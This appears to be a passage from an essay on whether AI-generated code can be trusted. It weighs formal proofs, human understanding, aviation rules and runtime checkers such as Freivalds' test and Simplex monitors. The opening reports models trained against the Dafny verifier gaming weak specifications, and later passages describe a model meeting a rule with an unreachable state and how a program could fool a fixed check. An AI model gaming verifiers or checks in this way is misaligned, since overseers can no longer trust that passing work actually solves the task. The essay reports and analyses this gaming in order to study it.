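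A weak specification can be gamed, even if a proof "cannot be gamed", as de Moura writes. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained open-source models by rewarding them whenever the Dafny verifier accepted their programs. Their score rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, partly because they had learned to exploit gaps in the specifications instead of solving the tasks. After Tan removed the faulty tasks and let the models respond to the verifier's errors, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to only 31.1%. Feng and colleagues found defects in about 10% of the reference specifications in two other published benchmarks, so some programs that pass those benchmarks may not solve the tasks either.

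Tan also tried Lean, where breaking each proof into smaller parts and repairing them raised the pass rate on a small set of vericoding tasks from 46.2% to 69.2% without changing the model. Results were still weak on tasks from a real cryptography library, where a proof depends on much of the surrounding code.

Stronger models have appeared since most of these experiments, and their record in mathematics suggests that the Lean figures are out of date. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of how the model wrote a Lean proof for each of ten new results. But most software lacks a precise statement of what to prove, which mathematicians had already written for most of those problems.

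### Proofs of running time

A proof can also establish how long an algorithm takes. AlphaEvolve and similar systems measure speed by running candidate algorithms. In *Agentic Algorithm Design* (Lehre, 2026), Claude models designed algorithms and proved limits on their running time in Lean, and nobody ran the algorithms to compare them.

Each algorithm had to find the highest-scoring string of *n* zeros and ones, and could only choose a string and learn its score. An algorithm's running time is the number of strings it tries. Random guessing needs about $2^n$ tries on average, which is impractical for long strings.

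To prove that an algorithm does better, the model defines its potential, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the algorithm still has to go and equals 0 when it has found the best string. The model then has to show three main things about every step before that:

- The potential falls by at least *ε* with probability at least *p*.
- It rises with probability at most *p*/2.
- It rises by more than *ε* with probability at most *εp*/4.

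The average fall per step is then at least

$$\varepsilon p-\varepsilon\cdot\frac{p}{2}-1\cdot\frac{\varepsilon p}{4}=\frac{\varepsilon p}{4}$$

Here *εp* is the expected progress. The next term is the largest loss that small setbacks can cause, and the last is the largest loss that large setbacks can cause, since the potential never exceeds 1. The potential also starts at 1 or less, so the algorithm needs at most 4/(*εp*) steps on average.

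Lehre invented one of the problems so that the models could not have seen a solution. The algorithm has to select as many of *n* points on a hidden ring as possible without selecting two neighbours. Lehre proved that a standard evolutionary algorithm needs exponentially many tries. The model's algorithm first tests points in pairs, because a pair's score shows whether the two points are neighbours. It uses these results to follow the ring from point to point, then selects every second point. Finding each neighbour takes a number of tries proportional to *n*, and there are about *n* neighbours to find, so the proved limit on the total number of tries grows only as $n^2$.

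Twelve of the 15 main runs ended with a limit checked by Lean, but not all of these were useful. One algorithm had a limit no better than random guessing. Two others learned the whole problem and then solved it by calculation, which doesn't matter when only tries are counted but could take very long on a real computer. An early version of the system also required each design to differ from random guessing in at least one state, but a model could satisfy this with a state the algorithm would never reach.

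Several of the proved limits were far too high. For one problem the model proved a limit of $4(n+1)(n+2)^2$ tries, which is about 4.2 million for *n* = 100, although earlier mathematical work puts the true average for that algorithm near 6,800. When Lehre supplied one extra inequality, another run arrived at essentially the same algorithm and proved a limit of about 112,000. The limit fell by a factor of 37 because the proof had improved, so someone who chose between algorithms by their proved limits could easily pick the slower one. This weakens Lehre's suggestion that checked proofs can replace trial runs in the search for algorithms. A few trial runs would have given a much better estimate for any particular *n*.

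### The Fourier transform

Trial runs would not have helped with OpenAI's recent results on the Fourier transform. The transform takes *n* samples of a signal, such as a sound recording, and finds how strong each frequency is. The obvious method takes about $n^2$ operations. Since 1965 the standard method has been the fast Fourier transform, or FFT, which takes a number proportional to *n* log *n*.

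In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that reduces this to $n(\log n)^{1-\varepsilon}$. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, gives *ε* as $10^{-13}$ and calls the result amazing but of no practical value for now. For a million samples, the formula gives a saving of about three parts in ten trillion, which no timing experiment could detect. Ignoring constant factors, the new method would halve the work only for a signal so long that writing down the number of samples would take $2^{10^{13}}$ binary digits.

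The same release included a slightly faster way to multiply large whole numbers, with an even smaller gain in the exponent, $2^{-182}$. David Harvey, who helped design the previous record holder, spent two weeks on it. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, reports understanding only a small fraction of the argument, mostly by questioning Claude, and calls the result plausible. Harvey knew of no Lean proof at the time and wrote that one would greatly increase confidence, assuming a Lean expert had checked the definitions and main statement.

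Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that only 127 of the 372 problems in that release had proof code. OpenAI soon withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts, all from the group without Lean proofs, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Three cases are too few to prove much, but they are consistent with the argument for checking.

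On November 24, OpenAI proved a much larger improvement, which Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains. The result concerns linear circuits, in which each gate adds two earlier values after multiplying them by constants, and the cost is the number of gates. For every small *ε* above zero, the fewest gates that can compute the transform lies between two limits:

$$c\,n\sqrt{\log n}\ \le\ \text{gates}\ \le\ C\,n(\log n)^{1/2+\varepsilon}$$

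Here *c* and *C* are constants, and *C* may depend on *ε*. The upper limit means that, for long enough signals, some circuits use far fewer gates than the FFT. The lower limit applies to every possible circuit, including those nobody has designed, so testing could not establish it.

OpenAI published Lean proofs of both limits, with a short file that defines a gate, the cost and the transform. According to Maier, the file matches the paper's claims. Within a day, a blogger called Ikesan rebuilt the proofs on a single Apple computer in about four hours and found no unfinished steps or added assumptions. When Ikesan changed the exponent in the statement to 1/3, the comparison failed, as it should have. Ikesan used Lean's standard kernel, so a fault in that kernel could have gone unnoticed. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), by Go Check Yourself, reports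 that the proof of a related OpenAI result, on the number of steps needed to multiply large matrices, passed two separate checkers, one written in C++ and one in Rust.

The proof doesn't guarantee a faster program. Maier calculates that with a million samples, replacing log *n* (about 20) with its square root (about 4.5) would make the transform at most four or five times faster, and constant factors could reduce or erase that gain. Maier also points out that OpenAI gave neither the constants nor an implementation, and that counting gates ignores the time needed to move data, which dominates in real FFT software. An engineer choosing a Fourier routine for an MRI scanner would still have to time the candidates.

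## The view that a person must understand the code and answer for it

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but somebody still has to decide whether the specification describes what people want, and what to change when they want something else. On the third view, only a person who understands the code can make these decisions well, and that person or their employer should answer for the result. Tests and proofs can help this person but can't replace them. The best arguments for this view come from 1979 and 1985, long before AI systems could write useful programs.

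### Programs and the people who know them

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that the main product of programming is what programmers learn while they write the code. Naur called this knowledge a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Someone who has a theory can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of a payroll program knows which pay rule each part of the code carries out, why the code does it that way, and where a new tax would fit.

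Naur's main example is a compiler. Group A had written one that worked well, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. Group B had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and group A's advice. When group A reviewed group B's plans, it saw at once that several of them ignored features that the compiler already had and that its documentation discussed at length. These plans relied instead on patches that would have ruined the compiler's simplicity. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without group A's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made that structure useless.

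In Naur's other example, programmers had worked on a 200,000-line factory-monitoring system since its design. They found its faults using little more than their own knowledge and the annotated code, while other teams with full documentation regularly got stuck.

Tests would not have protected the compiler's structure, because many different changes can give a program the same correct behaviour, and Naur thought that only people with the theory could tell which ones fit the design. He called a program dead once the team that held its theory had broken up, even if it still ran and produced useful results. By that definition, a generated algorithm is dead until people build a theory of it. Naur thought this was impossible from documentation alone, and so difficult in any case that he recommended discarding a dead program and writing a new one.

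Naur probably overstated the point, since two examples are thin evidence and coding agents now make useful changes to programs they have not seen before. But the damage to the compiler built up over ten years, so a short study of coding agents could easily miss similar damage. Some signs may appear earlier, since maintainers in a study by METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, rejected many changes that had passed the tests.

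### Why people believe proofs

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued against formal proofs of programs. They wrote that a proof in mathematics doesn't settle a question by itself. Its author explains it to colleagues, referees read it, and other mathematicians restate it in their own terms and use it in their work. Confidence in the proof grows if it survives this process. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map without giving neighbouring countries the same colour, but another mathematician found a fatal flaw in it eleven years later.

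Formal proofs of programs get no such attention because they are too long and dull for anyone to read. De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". The programmer still doesn't know the limits within which the program works, or what happens outside them. De Millo and colleagues also worried that trust in the message would lead people to remove safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verified programs, had made no special provision for handling errors because they expected every program to have a proof.

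Their objections about specifications may matter even more for AI-generated code. Someone has to use judgment to turn people's informal needs into a formal specification, and no proof can cover that step. They also argued that a proof has value only if the specification and the program come from independent sources. If a programmer adjusts the specification whenever the program fails to meet it, the two will eventually agree even if both are wrong, and a coding agent that writes both could reach that point in minutes.

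De Millo and colleagues didn't insist that people know why every algorithm works. They mention Reverse Cuthill-McKee, a method for reordering large tables of numbers. Programmers used it for years because it beat the older version in tests and in production, although nobody could prove it was better. A generated heuristic such as Google's scheduling rule could earn trust in the same way.

### The reply that nobody needs to read a proof

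De Millo and colleagues wrongly predicted that a verifier would never output "VERIFIED" for a real program. Thirty years later, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, cited machine-checked proofs for optimizing compilers and parts of operating systems. They compare a proof checker to a compiler. Nobody reads the machine code that a compiler produces, because people trust the compiler. A proof checker should be easier to trust, since it is much smaller and, as Kleppmann points out, has itself been verified.

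Human readers also have a mixed record in mathematics. Referees spent three years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres. They believed the proof, but it relied on so much computation that they couldn't check it thoroughly. Hales then started a project to check it by computer. Readers took eleven years to find the mistake in Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, which now has a machine-checked proof as well. Asperti and colleagues add that some short statements have only very long proofs, so anyone who insisted on reading every proof would have to give up some true results.

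The computer scientist Leslie Lamport answered De Millo and colleagues in a 1979 *Letter to the Editor*. He later wrote that they had made excellent observations but reached some wrong conclusions, and that they had argued against only the most naive supporters of verification.

Asperti and colleagues accept that someone must still judge the specification. They divide the work into a formal step, which shows that the program meets its specification, and an informal one, which shows that the specification meets users' expectations. A machine can do the formal step, but Kleppmann agrees that reading a specification still takes expertise.

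### Meyer's combination

Bertrand Meyer, who created the Eiffel programming language and is chief technology officer of the company behind it, wants both proof and human understanding. In *AI for Smarties*, a 2026 interview about his book of the same name, he says that people cannot use AI to develop software without understanding the code it produces, and that good programmers matter more than ever. He also warns that AI systems write so well that polished text is no longer a sign of careful thought. The same is probably true of tidy, well-commented code.

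But Meyer doesn't think that reading the code is enough. Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, repeats an argument by Edsger Dijkstra about programs with many parts. If each of *N* parts is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole program is correct with probability $p^N$:

$$0.999^{1000}\approx 0.37 \qquad\qquad 0.999^{5000}\approx 0.007$$

Even if each part has a 99.9% chance of being correct, a program with 1,000 parts has a 37% chance of being entirely correct, and one with 5,000 parts has less than a 1% chance. Meyer uses this calculation to argue against language models, but it applies equally to human reviewers who leave a fault in one part out of every thousand. It therefore supports proving code correct more than it supports having people read it.

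Meyer proposes that language models draft the code and the specification together in small steps, while a proof tool checks that they agree and people contribute "human insight and common sense". His talk in May 2026, announced in ACM's *Software Verification in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), added tests to this combination. Because the model drafts both the code and the specification, they aren't independent, and someone who knows what the program is for has to notice if they agree on the wrong thing. Meyer would ask for this much care in professional software, but not in casual programs such as a demonstration for investors.

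### How aviation treats generated code

Aircraft makers used code generators long before language models existed, so their industry already has rules for code that no person wrote. DO-178C is the main standard for software on aircraft, and DO-330 covers the tools that help produce it. Under these standards, a developer can qualify a generator by producing evidence that it works correctly, and then skip some checks on its output. Otherwise the developer must verify the output as if a person had written it.

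The amount of evidence a tool needs depends on what its mistakes could do. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, accepts both standards and lists five levels of tool qualification in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017). A tool that writes Level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, needs the strictest level. A tool that only checks such software needs the fourth or fifth, because it can miss a fault but can't add one. The FAA, the American regulator, has closely matching guidance.

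A language model would be very hard to qualify. ELISA's *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), a presentation from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, notes that AI output is probabilistic, while qualification assumes that tools are predictable. It concludes that a human must remain part of the process until the standard changes.

Meyer says in his interview that language models are not truly non-deterministic, and a developer who controls the software can largely make a model repeat its answers. But the developer would also have to state what code the model should produce for every request and show that it does so. Nobody knows how to do that, so it may be a bigger obstacle than varying output. EASA also expects a new analysis whenever a qualified tool changes, and suppliers often replace their models within months.

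For now, this leaves verifying the output. Reviewers compare the code with its requirements, and testers write tests based on those requirements and measure how much of the code the tests run. These checks don't depend on who wrote the code. The company seeking approval must carry them out and produce the evidence, so it answers for generated code just as it does for handwritten code. In a 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA applies the same principle to AI tools. A tool may need no qualification if its users fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output without such checks, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

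A proof checker might do part of this work, since EASA also accepts a supplement on formal methods, DO-333. A language model could then write both the code and the proof, and the developer would have to qualify only the checker. People would still have to review the requirements. EASA also recommends that developers of Level A and B software consider adding run-time protections, because static analysis or probability estimates alone may not be enough. The designers of Euclid had thought they could do without such protections.

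Rules specific to AI are at an earlier stage. EASA's first proposal covers machine learning and leaves generative AI for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. EASA (2026) also invited comments until August 12 on a new version of its AI concept paper. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026) lists a draft international standard, ISO 22440, which has an appendix on qualifying AI tools, and an aviation standard, ED-324, which is planned for the end of 2026.

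### Whether people read the code

Ordinary software companies have no such obligations, and many of their programmers don't always check what AI systems write. LeadDev's *You can't verify all the AI-generated code* (2026) reports a survey of more than 1,100 developers by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code. In the survey, 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before adding it to a project. Sonar benefits if people worry about unchecked code, but developers may exaggerate how careful they are, and some may count running the tests as a check. The share who always read and understand the code could be well below half.

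People who look at the code can still miss serious faults. Christian Kästner, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, asked a class to fix a security weakness in an AI agent. The students' coding assistant suggested a two-phase confirmation procedure that sounded robust but didn't work. Kästner told LeadDev that about 80% of the students lost points because they believed it. Meyer describes an experiment in which programmers tried to repair faulty programs with a language model's help. Some followed a plausible but wrong suggestion and kept asking the model for improvements, usually until they gave up.

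Experienced reviewers might do better than students, and neither account gives the share of faults that a careful professional would find. A company that relies on review could measure that share by planting faults in some changes and counting how many its reviewers catch, as mutation testing does for automated tests.

### More code than anyone can read

The main difficulty for this view is that AI systems write code faster than people can read it. Anthropic's coding agents wrote their 100,000-line compiler in two weeks. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need 500 hours to read it, or more than 12 working weeks. Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, points out that people come to understand code as they write it, while reviewers of machine-written code have to build that understanding afterwards. Justin Megawarne, who co-founded the software consultancy Megaslice, told LeadDev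 that most people didn't understand their codebases even before AI. If he is right, many software teams never met this standard.

Discovery loops produce even more code, but only the programs that go into use need a careful reader. AlphaEvolve can write tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long, in one experiment, and *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* says there is little value in showing a person all of them. In that study, an AI assistant also wrote code that draws each candidate's result, so that mathematicians could judge it without reading the program. A picture can help someone judge one arrangement of spheres, but it is much less useful for judging whether the program would work on other problems.

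People who hold this view can reply that developers should make smaller changes. Megawarne recommends clear specifications and manageable components, so that people keep what he calls "intellectual control". A reader can follow a 50-line change much more easily than a 5,000-line one. But 100,000 lines take about as long to read in small pieces as in large ones, and some faults appear only when the pieces run together. Naur would probably have wanted people to help design the program too, since he thought programmers learned a program's theory by working alongside those who already had it. His advice to rewrite dead programs takes less work to follow now that agents can write the code, but the new program would also be dead from the start if nobody took part in its design.

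Developers can also choose readable algorithms, even if those algorithms score slightly worse. Google's scheduling rule fits on one line, so a careful reader can spot the division by zero that might not show up in simulation. An evaluator could favor readable programs by subtracting points for length, although this might rule out some of the best programs.

The remaining option is to release code more slowly. Kästner argues that more code is not necessarily better, and that much of the extra code is disposable tools that nobody would have bothered to write before. Reviewers could spend less time on those and more on critical systems. Slower release might also cost less than it seems to. Meyer estimates that writing code makes up only 10 to 20% of the cost of a professional project, so even if AI systems wrote all the code for free, the company would save at most a fifth. One serious fault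 that a careful reader would have caught could cancel much of that saving.

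## The view that untrusted code can be used if its answers are checked

Reading 100,000 lines of generated code takes about three months, but checking one answer the code produces may take a fraction of a second. On the fourth view, people can therefore use a program that nobody has understood or proved correct, as long as it can only propose answers and a small trusted program checks each one before anything depends on it.

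Checking the answers of untrusted code works when confirming an answer is much easier than finding it. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some effort, but multiplying 83 by 97 to confirm the answer is easy. *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) turned this idea into a theory of program checking, in which a checker looks at a program's answer to one input. If the program is right on all inputs, the checker must accept the answer with high probability. If the answer is wrong, the checker must reject it with high probability. If the answer is right but the program is wrong on some other input, the checker may accept or reject. Acceptance is therefore evidence only about that answer, and each new answer needs its own check.

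### Freivalds' test

Rūsiņš Freivalds published a classic example in 1977. Suppose an untrusted program returns *C* as the product of two *n* × *n* matrices, *A* and *B*. The checker picks a column *r* of *n* random zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. Since *Br* is a single column, the checker never has to multiply one matrix by another.

Ji, Mascagni and Li (2017), in *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, give an example in which a memory fault swaps the two columns of the product:

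$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&3\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&-6\\1&6\end{pmatrix},\quad AB=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&6\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}6&5\\6&7\end{pmatrix}$$

If *r* is (1, 0), then *Br* is (1, 1) and *A*(*Br*) is (5, 7), but *Cr* is (6, 6), so the checker rejects *C*. The vector (0, 1) also exposes the fault. The other two possible vectors, (0, 0) and (1, 1), do not, so one trial catches this fault half the time.

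No wrong product has a better chance of passing. Let *D* be the difference *AB* − *C*. If *C* is wrong, *D* has at least one entry $d_{ij}$ that isn't zero, and entry *i* of *Dr* is

$$(Dr)_i = d_{ij}\,r_j+\sum_{k\neq j} d_{ik}\,r_k$$

Changing $r_j$ from 0 to 1 changes the total by $d_{ij}$, whatever the sum on the right is, so at most one of the two choices can make the total zero. A wrong product therefore passes a trial with probability at most 1/2, while a correct product always passes. The probability that a wrong product passes 20 independent trials is at most $1/2^{20}$, which is less than one in a million.

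Unlike random testing, Freivalds' test gives a guarantee for every input, even one an attacker has chosen, because the only randomness is in the checker's choice of *r*. The test can also catch hardware faults. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) cites studies of large computer fleets in which about one processor core in a thousand gave wrong results without reporting an error. Comparing the 4,096 coefficients of AlphaEvolve's matrix scheme can't reveal such faults, and neither can a Lean proof.

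Each trial takes about $3n^2$ multiplications, while the standard way of multiplying the matrices takes $n^3$. For *n* = 1,000, 20 trials take 6% as many multiplications as multiplying the matrices again, and for *n* = 10,000 they take 0.6% as many. Below *n* = 60 they take more than the matrix multiplication itself. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) makes the test optional for this reason and leaves it off in all its experiments. *Maverick* (2026) notes that the test also saves nothing when *B* is a single column, since the checker could compute the answer just as quickly.

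### Fresh randomness and rounding error

The limit of 1/2 holds only if the program outputs *C* before the checker picks *r*. Suppose the program has access to *r* in advance, and *r* has a 1 in position *j*. It can put *A*(*Br*) in column *j* of its answer and zeros everywhere else. Then *Cr* equals *A*(*Br*), although almost every entry of *C* may be wrong. This takes far less computation than multiplying the matrices, so a discovery loop that rewarded speed and always used the same vector would favour programs that did this.

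Accidental faults can also escape a fixed check. Some older methods compare the row and column sums of the product with the correct sums. Checking row sums is the same as always choosing a vector of ones. Ji and colleagues show that these methods miss the swapped columns every time.

Alpay and Başaran attacked their own checker. When the attacker could predict the vector *r*, a product that was wrong by half its total size passed, and it also passed on four machines that used the same vector. They solve this by calculating *r* from the claimed product *C* with a scrambling function, so that any change to *C* also changes *r*. The checker must also make sure that nobody replaces the product after the test, so *Trusted Hardware Acceleration* freezes a copy of *C* and lets later steps read only that copy.

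Computers also round most decimals, so *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* usually differ slightly even when *C* is as accurate as the hardware allows. *TAO* (2025) notes that the same neural network can give slightly different outputs even on repeated runs on one chip. The checker therefore has to allow some difference, but it will reject good answers if it allows too little and accept bad ones if it allows too much.

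Alpay and Başaran measured the differences for correct products on each device and set the limit at three times the largest difference. In one experiment, the limit was 0.000606 and a correct product scored 0.000306. When they flipped a single bit in that product, the score rose to 0.00201 and the checker rejected it. The checker would have accepted an error small enough to keep the score below the limit.

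*Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) argues that setting an error limit from one program's measured error is circular, and that people should derive the limit from the number format and the accuracy they need. This objection matters most for generated code. If a new program makes the same small mistake every time, and its own outputs set the limit, the limit will be loose enough to let the mistake through. Measuring a reference program instead would avoid this.

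### Programs that return certificates

Freivalds' test needs only the answer, but many answers are hard to check without more information. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) recommends that programs return this information, called a certificate, with every answer.

Suppose a host wants to seat guests at two tables so that no two people who dislike each other share a table. Mathematicians call this two-colouring a graph. If a program only replies that it is impossible, the host can't tell whether the program made a mistake. A certifying program returns either a seating plan or a ring of an odd number of guests in which no one can sit with the next person. For example, suppose Ann, Ben and Cas all dislike each other. If Ann sits at table 1, Ben must sit at table 2, and Cas must then sit at table 1 with Ann, which isn't allowed. Any odd ring fails in the same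 way, because the guests must alternate between tables and the last one ends up with the first.

To find the certificate, the program seats one guest, puts everyone who dislikes that guest at the other table, then puts everyone who dislikes those guests at the first table, and so on. For each guest it seats, it records which earlier guest determined the choice of table. If two people who dislike each other end up at the same table, the program follows these records back from both of them until the two trails meet. The guests on the two trails form an odd ring. The host has to understand why an odd ring rules out a plan, but not why the program can always find either a plan or an odd ring.

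Mehlhorn and his colleague Näher adopted certificates because of a bug. In 1991 they added a program to LEDA, their library of algorithms, that tested whether a network could be drawn without crossing lines. Two years later a researcher sent them a network that the program had rejected, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. The algorithm was correct, but the code contained a mistake that took them several days to find. The later version returns either a drawing without crossings or a part of the network that cannot be drawn without them. It has about 900 lines, and its checkers have 130. Another LEDA program, which pairs up as many points of a network as possible, has 280 lines, and its checker has 26.

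People wrote these programs, but an evaluator could also reward a generated algorithm only when its answers came with valid certificates. Producing certificates can add a lot of computing time, though. One standard problem is to decide whether a network stays connected after losing any two points. In 2010 the fastest known certifying method took time proportional to the square of the network's size, while ordinary methods took time proportional to the size itself. McConnell and colleagues prove that any deterministic program can produce certificates with little extra work, but their certificates include a formal proof that the program is correct, so the method only helps people who already have that proof.

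### A fallback that takes over in time

When a check fails, the fallback has to produce the answer instead. Suppose the fallback is the old program, and that the new program takes a third of the old one's time and the check takes a tenth. The combination is faster on average unless more than about 57% of answers fail. But when an answer fails, the whole process takes 43% longer than running the old program alone, which could be too slow for something like a car's brakes.

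Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes the Simplex architecture, a solution for machines that have to keep moving. It has a fast or efficient controller that nobody has proved safe, a simpler controller that has been proved safe, and a monitor that can switch between them. The monitor has to switch to the simpler controller before the machine leaves the safe region, which contains every state from which that controller can still prevent an accident.

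For example, suppose an unproven program drives a car towards an obstacle at distance *d*, and the fallback simply brakes. The car's speed is *v* and its brakes slow it at rate *b*. The monitor checks every *Δ* seconds, and in between the unproven program might accelerate at up to rate *a*. The monitor should leave that program in control only if

$$d \;\ge\; v\Delta+\tfrac{1}{2}a\Delta^2+\frac{(v+a\Delta)^2}{2b}$$

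The first two terms are the furthest the car could travel before the next check, and the last is the distance it would then need to stop. At 20 metres per second, with *b* = 5, *a* = 2 and a check every tenth of a second, the monitor has to switch at about 42.8 metres. Braking alone takes 40 metres, so the other 2.8 allow for what the program might do before the next check. The formula doesn't depend on how the unproven program works, so an AI system could have written that program.

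Sha's example from industry is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The plane gets the main controller's better performance while staying within the limits the older design can handle.

### Staged release and rollback

Engineers can rarely write a formula for the safe region of an online service, so they limit the damage by releasing a new version in stages, as Google usually does with Borg. They might run it on 1% of machines, compare its errors and delays with those of the old version, and then expand to 10%, 50% and finally all machines. They keep the old version ready, and if the measurements get worse, they or an automatic rule can return to it (a rollback).

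Unlike Freivalds' test, this method can miss rare faults. Suppose a service handles 100 million requests a day and normally fails on one in a thousand. New code released to 1% of traffic would handle a million requests a day and have about 1,000 failures, give or take about 30. A new fault that affects one request in 10,000 would add 100 failures, which engineers would probably notice. A fault that affects one in 100,000 would add only ten, too few to stand out, but after full release it would cause 1,000 failures a day.

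A rollback restores the program but not always its data. If the new version has saved customer records in a format the old one can't read, rolling back could make things worse. Engineers can avoid this by making the new version write both formats until they are confident in it.

### A trusted allocator for transport networks

Another way to limit a program is to let it choose only among options that trusted code has already found acceptable, as with Google's scheduling rule. *From Intents to Algorithms* (Ojaghi, Vilalta and Muñoz, 2026) applies this to transport networks, which carry data traffic between places. Each request for capacity has two endpoints, a bandwidth, a maximum delay and a priority. When the network can't carry all the requests, it needs a rule for which ones to accept and where to route them.

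In their design, a language model writes only two scoring rules. One sets the order of the requests, and the other ranks the possible routes for each. The rules have to use a restricted language without unlimited loops or access to files and networks, and they can return only scores. A trusted allocator does the rest:

1. It lists a few possible routes for each request and removes any that are too slow.
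2. It takes the requests in the order given by the first rule and tries each one's routes in the order given by the second.
3. It accepts the first route on which every link has enough spare capacity, and adds the request's bandwidth to those links. If no route has room, it rejects the request.

Ojaghi and colleagues prove that this never overloads a link. If every link starts within its capacity and the allocator adds traffic only where it fits, every link stays within its capacity after any number of requests. The proof holds for any pair of rules, including random ones. It assumes that the allocator has correct figures for the network and finishes updating the loads for one request before it considers the next. Otherwise, the allocator could accept two requests for 6 units each on a link with only 10 units free.

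The guarantee covers only the limits that the allocator enforces. A rule that put emergency calls last would satisfy all those limits, so a rule's quality still has to be tested.

The published experiments used an evolutionary search to tune ten numbers in a fixed type of rule, and did not use a language model. On 150 new cases in a simulated network with 28 nodes, the tuned rule achieved on average 95.8% of the best possible total priority, compared with 95.2% for random search with the same number of attempts and 94.0% for a simple handwritten rule that accepted the highest priorities first. An exact solver took about 26 milliseconds to find the best allocation, while the tuned rule took 1.6 milliseconds. But on networks with 168 nodes, the solver couldn't confirm a best allocation within two seconds in any of five cases, so larger networks would probably need a heuristic.

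Ojaghi and colleagues also tuned rules on a published model of a national network and tested them on 12 city networks not used in the search. The allocator kept all 1,536 runs within the capacity and delay limits, as the proof guarantees. However, the search found little worth using. The rules tuned for priority scored 0.9794 on the national network, against 0.9785 for the handwritten rule, and 0.6134 against 0.6126 on the city networks.

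The proof would also cover rules written by a language model, as long as they could do nothing except return scores. Nobody has tested whether the restricted language would enforce this limit on real generated code, or whether a model would find better rules than the search did. The experiments also left out simultaneous requests and the behaviour of physical equipment.

### What checkers miss

Checking an answer doesn't reveal some important properties of the program that produced it. A program could multiply two matrices correctly and also send them to a stranger. Running it without network access would prevent that, but its running time might still reveal something about secret data. Fairness usually can't be judged from one answer either. A lender might find each of a program's refusals reasonable, and discover only after thousands of decisions that it rejects applicants from one group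 more often than equally reliable applicants from another.

It can also be hard to check that an answer is the best possible. A user can easily confirm that a delivery route visits every address, but there is no known quick way to confirm that no shorter route exists. Some problems do allow such a check, as with LEDA's pairing program, whose certificate proves that no larger set of pairs is possible. In bin packing, dividing the total size of the items by the size of a bin gives a minimum number of bins, so a user can at least see how far a packing could be from the best.

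Other checks need little computation only if they can report mistakes late. A priority queue is a waiting list that always returns the most urgent item. McConnell and colleagues show that a checker that catches every mistake immediately has to do about as much work as the queue itself. A checker that does much less work can catch every mistake eventually, but by then a hospital using the queue might already have treated the wrong patient first.

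Checkers can also be wrong. *A note on "achieving security, robust cheating resistance, and high-efficiency for outsourcing large matrix multiplication computation to a malicious cloud"* (2016) examines a published method for checking matrix products from an untrusted cloud. The method was designed for ordinary decimal numbers, but its central equation holds only in exact arithmetic, so rounding error breaks it. A checker for sorting can fail more simply if it doesn't keep its own copy of the input, because the program could change the original list to match a wrong output.

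A monitor also depends on its assumptions about the world. On an icy road, the car's brakes might slow it at only half the expected rate, so it would need 80 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. The monitor would still not switch to the fallback until the car was 42.8 metres from the obstacle, and the car would hit it even though the fallback braked correctly. Engineers can design the monitor to assume weaker braking, but it will then interrupt the better controller more often.

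Finally, a fallback can replace a wrong answer only if the answer has not already led to something irreversible, such as a sent email or an injection. A bank could hold large payments until a slower check finishes, and a hospital could require a nurse to confirm each dose, but both would lose some of the speed that made the new program attractive.

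## How well passing the tests predicts correct behaviour

People who hold the four views disagree first about how well passing its tests predicts that a program will behave correctly. In one ideal case, statistics gives an exact answer.

### What a run of passes can show

Suppose a program gives a wrong answer with probability *p* on each input it meets in use, and a tester draws *n* inputs at random from the same operating conditions. The program passes every test with probability $(1-p)^n$. If that probability is below 5%, the tester can rule out that value of *p* with 95% confidence. The limit is therefore

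$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If an algorithm passes 3,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 0.1%. After only 20 tests without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 14%.

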